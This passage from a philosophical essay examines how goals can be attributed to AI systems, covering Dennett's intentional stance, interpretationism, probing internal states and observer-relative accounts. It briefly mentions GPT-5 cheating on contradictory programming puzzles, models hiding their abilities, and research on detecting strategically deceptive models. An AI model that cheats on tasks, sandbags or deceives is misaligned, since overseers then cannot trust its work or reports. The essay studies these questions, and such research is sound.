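Daniel Dennett argued that people can predict what something will do in three ways. From the *physical stance*, they use the laws of physics and the state of its parts. From the *design stance*, they assume it will do what it was designed to do, so they expect an alarm clock set for seven to ring at seven. From the *intentional stance*, they treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act to get what it wants. Dennett held that anything whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in detail from the intentional stance really has beliefs and desires, and that there is nothing more to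 having them than being predictable in this way.

A forum post, *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, applies this to language models. It argues that treating a model as a conversational partner helps people get useful answers from it, while knowing about its network layers and graphics cards makes hardly any difference.

Dennett's best argument is that the other stances miss a real pattern in behavior. He imagined Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's body from physics alone, including the exact sounds he will make when he orders some shares. But they would not see that he could have placed the same order in countless other ways, with the same effect on the market. The pattern that unites all these movements is that he wants to buy the shares.

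One objection is that such predictions are too easy. People can predict a thermostat by saying that it wants the room to be at 20°C, yet few think it wants anything. Dennett accepted that even a thermostat has very minimal beliefs, and held that it differs from a person only in degree. His view seems acceptable if we only want to know what goal a system is pursuing, because a very simple goal can still be the right one to attribute.

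On this view, a system that failed was trying to reach a goal if we can best predict its behaviour by assuming that it pursued that goal with whatever limits and false beliefs it had. This test gives a clear answer for most of the maze agent's runs, but not about the key if "wants the key a little" and "is easily distracted by keys" predict the same moves in every maze. Dennett thought that in such cases there is no further fact to discover.

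### What ChatGPT wants

Dennett's view is a form of *interpretationism*. According to Lederman and Mahowald (2024), interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They stress that a system can meet this condition without being conscious or intelligent, and that very simple creatures could do so. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply this approach to language models in *What Does ChatGPT Want? An Interpretationist Guide* (2025).

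Interpretationism is attractive mainly because it matches how people learn what others want. People have attributed goals to each other for thousands of years without looking inside anyone's head, and it would be strange if a discovery about neurons could show that nobody had ever wanted anything. If behavior is enough evidence for people, it is hard to explain why it should never be enough for a program.

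Ned Block objected that behaviour could be right for the wrong reasons. He imagined a machine with a stored reply to every possible conversation of a certain length. It would talk like an intelligent person, but only by looking up its replies. Similarly, someone could record every move a planner makes in a set of mazes, including its mistakes, and store them in a table. A program that used the table would fail exactly as the planner did, but it would be odd to say it had been trying to reach the goal.

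An interpretationist can answer that behaviour includes what a system would do in new situations. The table has no entries for a new maze, so moving one wall would show that the system was only following a table. Block's machine avoids this problem by having an entry for every situation, but it would need far more entries than anyone could store. The objection may refute interpretationism as a definition, but it gives little reason to distrust behavioural evidence about systems that people can build.

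A more practical problem is that a language model's behaviour can change a great deal with the wording of a prompt, as GPT-5's cheating rate did on the contradictory programming puzzles. Goldstein and Levinstein think the crucial question for interpretationists is whether a model's outputs are stable enough that goals best explain them. They find models' behaviour in games suggestive but the evidence as a whole inconclusive.

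The instability may matter less for judging a single failure. A person can want to win on Monday and not care on Tuesday, and an observer of Monday's match only needs to know what the person wanted that day. An interpretationist could likewise attribute a goal to a model for one conversation, as long as its behaviour would have been stable under changes that did not affect the task. If the behaviour would have changed whenever someone replaced a word with a synonym, no goal explains it well, and interpretationism implies that the model was not trying to do the task, even if it succeeded.

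### Goals as states inside the system

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers argues for looking inside AI systems and interpreting them in terms of attitudes such as belief and desire. He challenges researchers to do *thought logging*, which means keeping a running record of a system's relevant attitudes. He would use evidence from behaviour as well as from mechanisms. He also has some sympathy for the approach of the previous section. In a passage quoted in Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025), he says that models plausibly have beliefs and desires if a view of that kind is correct.

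Such a log would be most useful for distinguishing a model that can't solve a problem from one that is hiding its ability, because both may write the same wrong answer. If the log showed that a model had represented the correct answer and chosen another, an observer would know that it wasn't trying to answer correctly.

Experiments on rhyming suggest that something like this is possible. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Before the model wrote the second line, its activations represented possible last words, including "rabbit", which it then used to end the line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending with "habit". If a user had interrupted the original line halfway through, the activations would still have shown which word the model was writing toward. This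 is better evidence of an aim than the maze experiments provide, because suppressing the represented word also changed the words leading up to the rhyme.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that evidence from internals alone can identify beliefs, desires or intentions. They discuss four conditions that other philosophers have proposed for an internal state to count as a belief. The state should generally be accurate, fit with the system's other beliefs, occur across different topics, and guide what the system does. The maze agent's decoded map meets these conditions only partly. It was fairly accurate, but it often showed the agent in several places at once, though this may have represented uncertainty. The researchers looked for the map only in mazes, and patching did not establish that it guided the agent's moves.

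Friedman and Duede add that meeting all four might not be enough, because people can also act on things they merely accept. Someone who leaves early for the airport may be acting as if traffic will be heavy without believing it will. To tell acceptance from belief, an observer has to see whether she would still act that way if the stakes were lower. A probe that finds "heavy traffic" represented in her head does not show whether she believes it or merely accepts it.

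Goals are even harder to probe for. Researchers could train a probe on mazes because they already knew where the walls were, but to train one for goals, they would need many examples in which they already knew the model's goal. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that efforts to detect models that strategically deceive people face this problem, because researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. For instance, a model told to play a deceptive character may be trying to deceive or may just be following instructions.

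Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe something false, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. They suggest watching what it does when its owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, the simpler explanation, that it has learned whining opens doors, is more likely. The label therefore comes from how the dog behaves when circumstances change, so a probe trained on such labels would depend on the behavioural tests it was supposed to improve on.

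A probe trained on clear cases might still work on unclear ones, just as a doctor can check a new blood test against patients with an obvious disease and then use it on others. But someone has to confirm that the unclear cases resemble the clear ones. If goals are internal states, a failed system either was or wasn't trying, even if its behaviour would never reveal which. At present, researchers can seldom tell by examining the system's internal states.

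### Goals as a fit with an observer's model

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) deny that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. They argue that a measurement shows only how well a system fits the formal model someone chose to describe it.

One of their arguments uses two mice that can smell a piece of cheese and can watch each other. One mouse walks away from the cheese. It looks incompetent or uninterested if the observer's model contains only that mouse and the cheese, but once the model includes the other mouse, the first may be bluffing to lead its rival astray. To tell whether it is bluffing, the observer has to model what each mouse thinks the other is thinking. The calculations soon become unmanageable, so the observer has to simplify the model, and the answer will depend on how.

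An observer can describe a goal in more or less detail. A mouse that goes to the cheese might want this cheese, any cheese, or just something yellow. It might want to eat the cheese now or save it for later. Each of these is a different goal, and a measurement can only compare the goals the observer thought of.

Both arguments are correct about what an observer has to choose, but their conclusion doesn't follow. The observer can remove the second mouse and see whether the first still walks away from the cheese. If it does, it wasn't bluffing, whatever model he started with. He can also offer it yellow wax to see whether it goes after any yellow object. Langosco and colleagues did something similar when they moved the coin in CoinRun and found that their network mostly kept moving to the right. The observer's choice of which goals to compare doesn't determine how the mouse responds to the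 wax. How well a particular model fits a particular system is also a fact about that system, since anyone who calculates it correctly will get the same result.

Rajcic and Søgaard also object to looking for goals inside systems. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and then trained probes to tell from a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that goals are not directly encoded, because systems can pursue the same goal in too many ways.

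This experiment is a poor guide to the studies of mazes and rhymes. Those studies examined activations within a single model, where the same information is more likely to take the same form each time, while these probes had to compare the raw weights of hundreds of separate networks. The weights did contain information about the tasks, since anyone could have identified the tasks by running the networks, so the probes' failure shows only that this information is hard to find in the weights.

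Rajcic and Søgaard cite a finding about real mice that is a greater challenge to the search for internal goals. El-Gaby and colleagues found brain cells that tracked a mouse's progress through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard take this to mean that a mouse can reach a goal without representing the goal itself. If so, a probe might find no representation of a goal in a system that is pursuing it.

They concede that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. On their view, though, "it was trying and failed" can only mean that a model of the system as trying fits its behaviour well. Their view is most plausible for very fine distinctions. If the maze agent would behave the same way whether it wanted the key itself or wanted to make progress in a game, and nothing inside it distinguished the two, there would be no point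 in asking which it wanted. But whether it was heading for the goal square at all is a much coarser question, which researchers can answer by moving the square.
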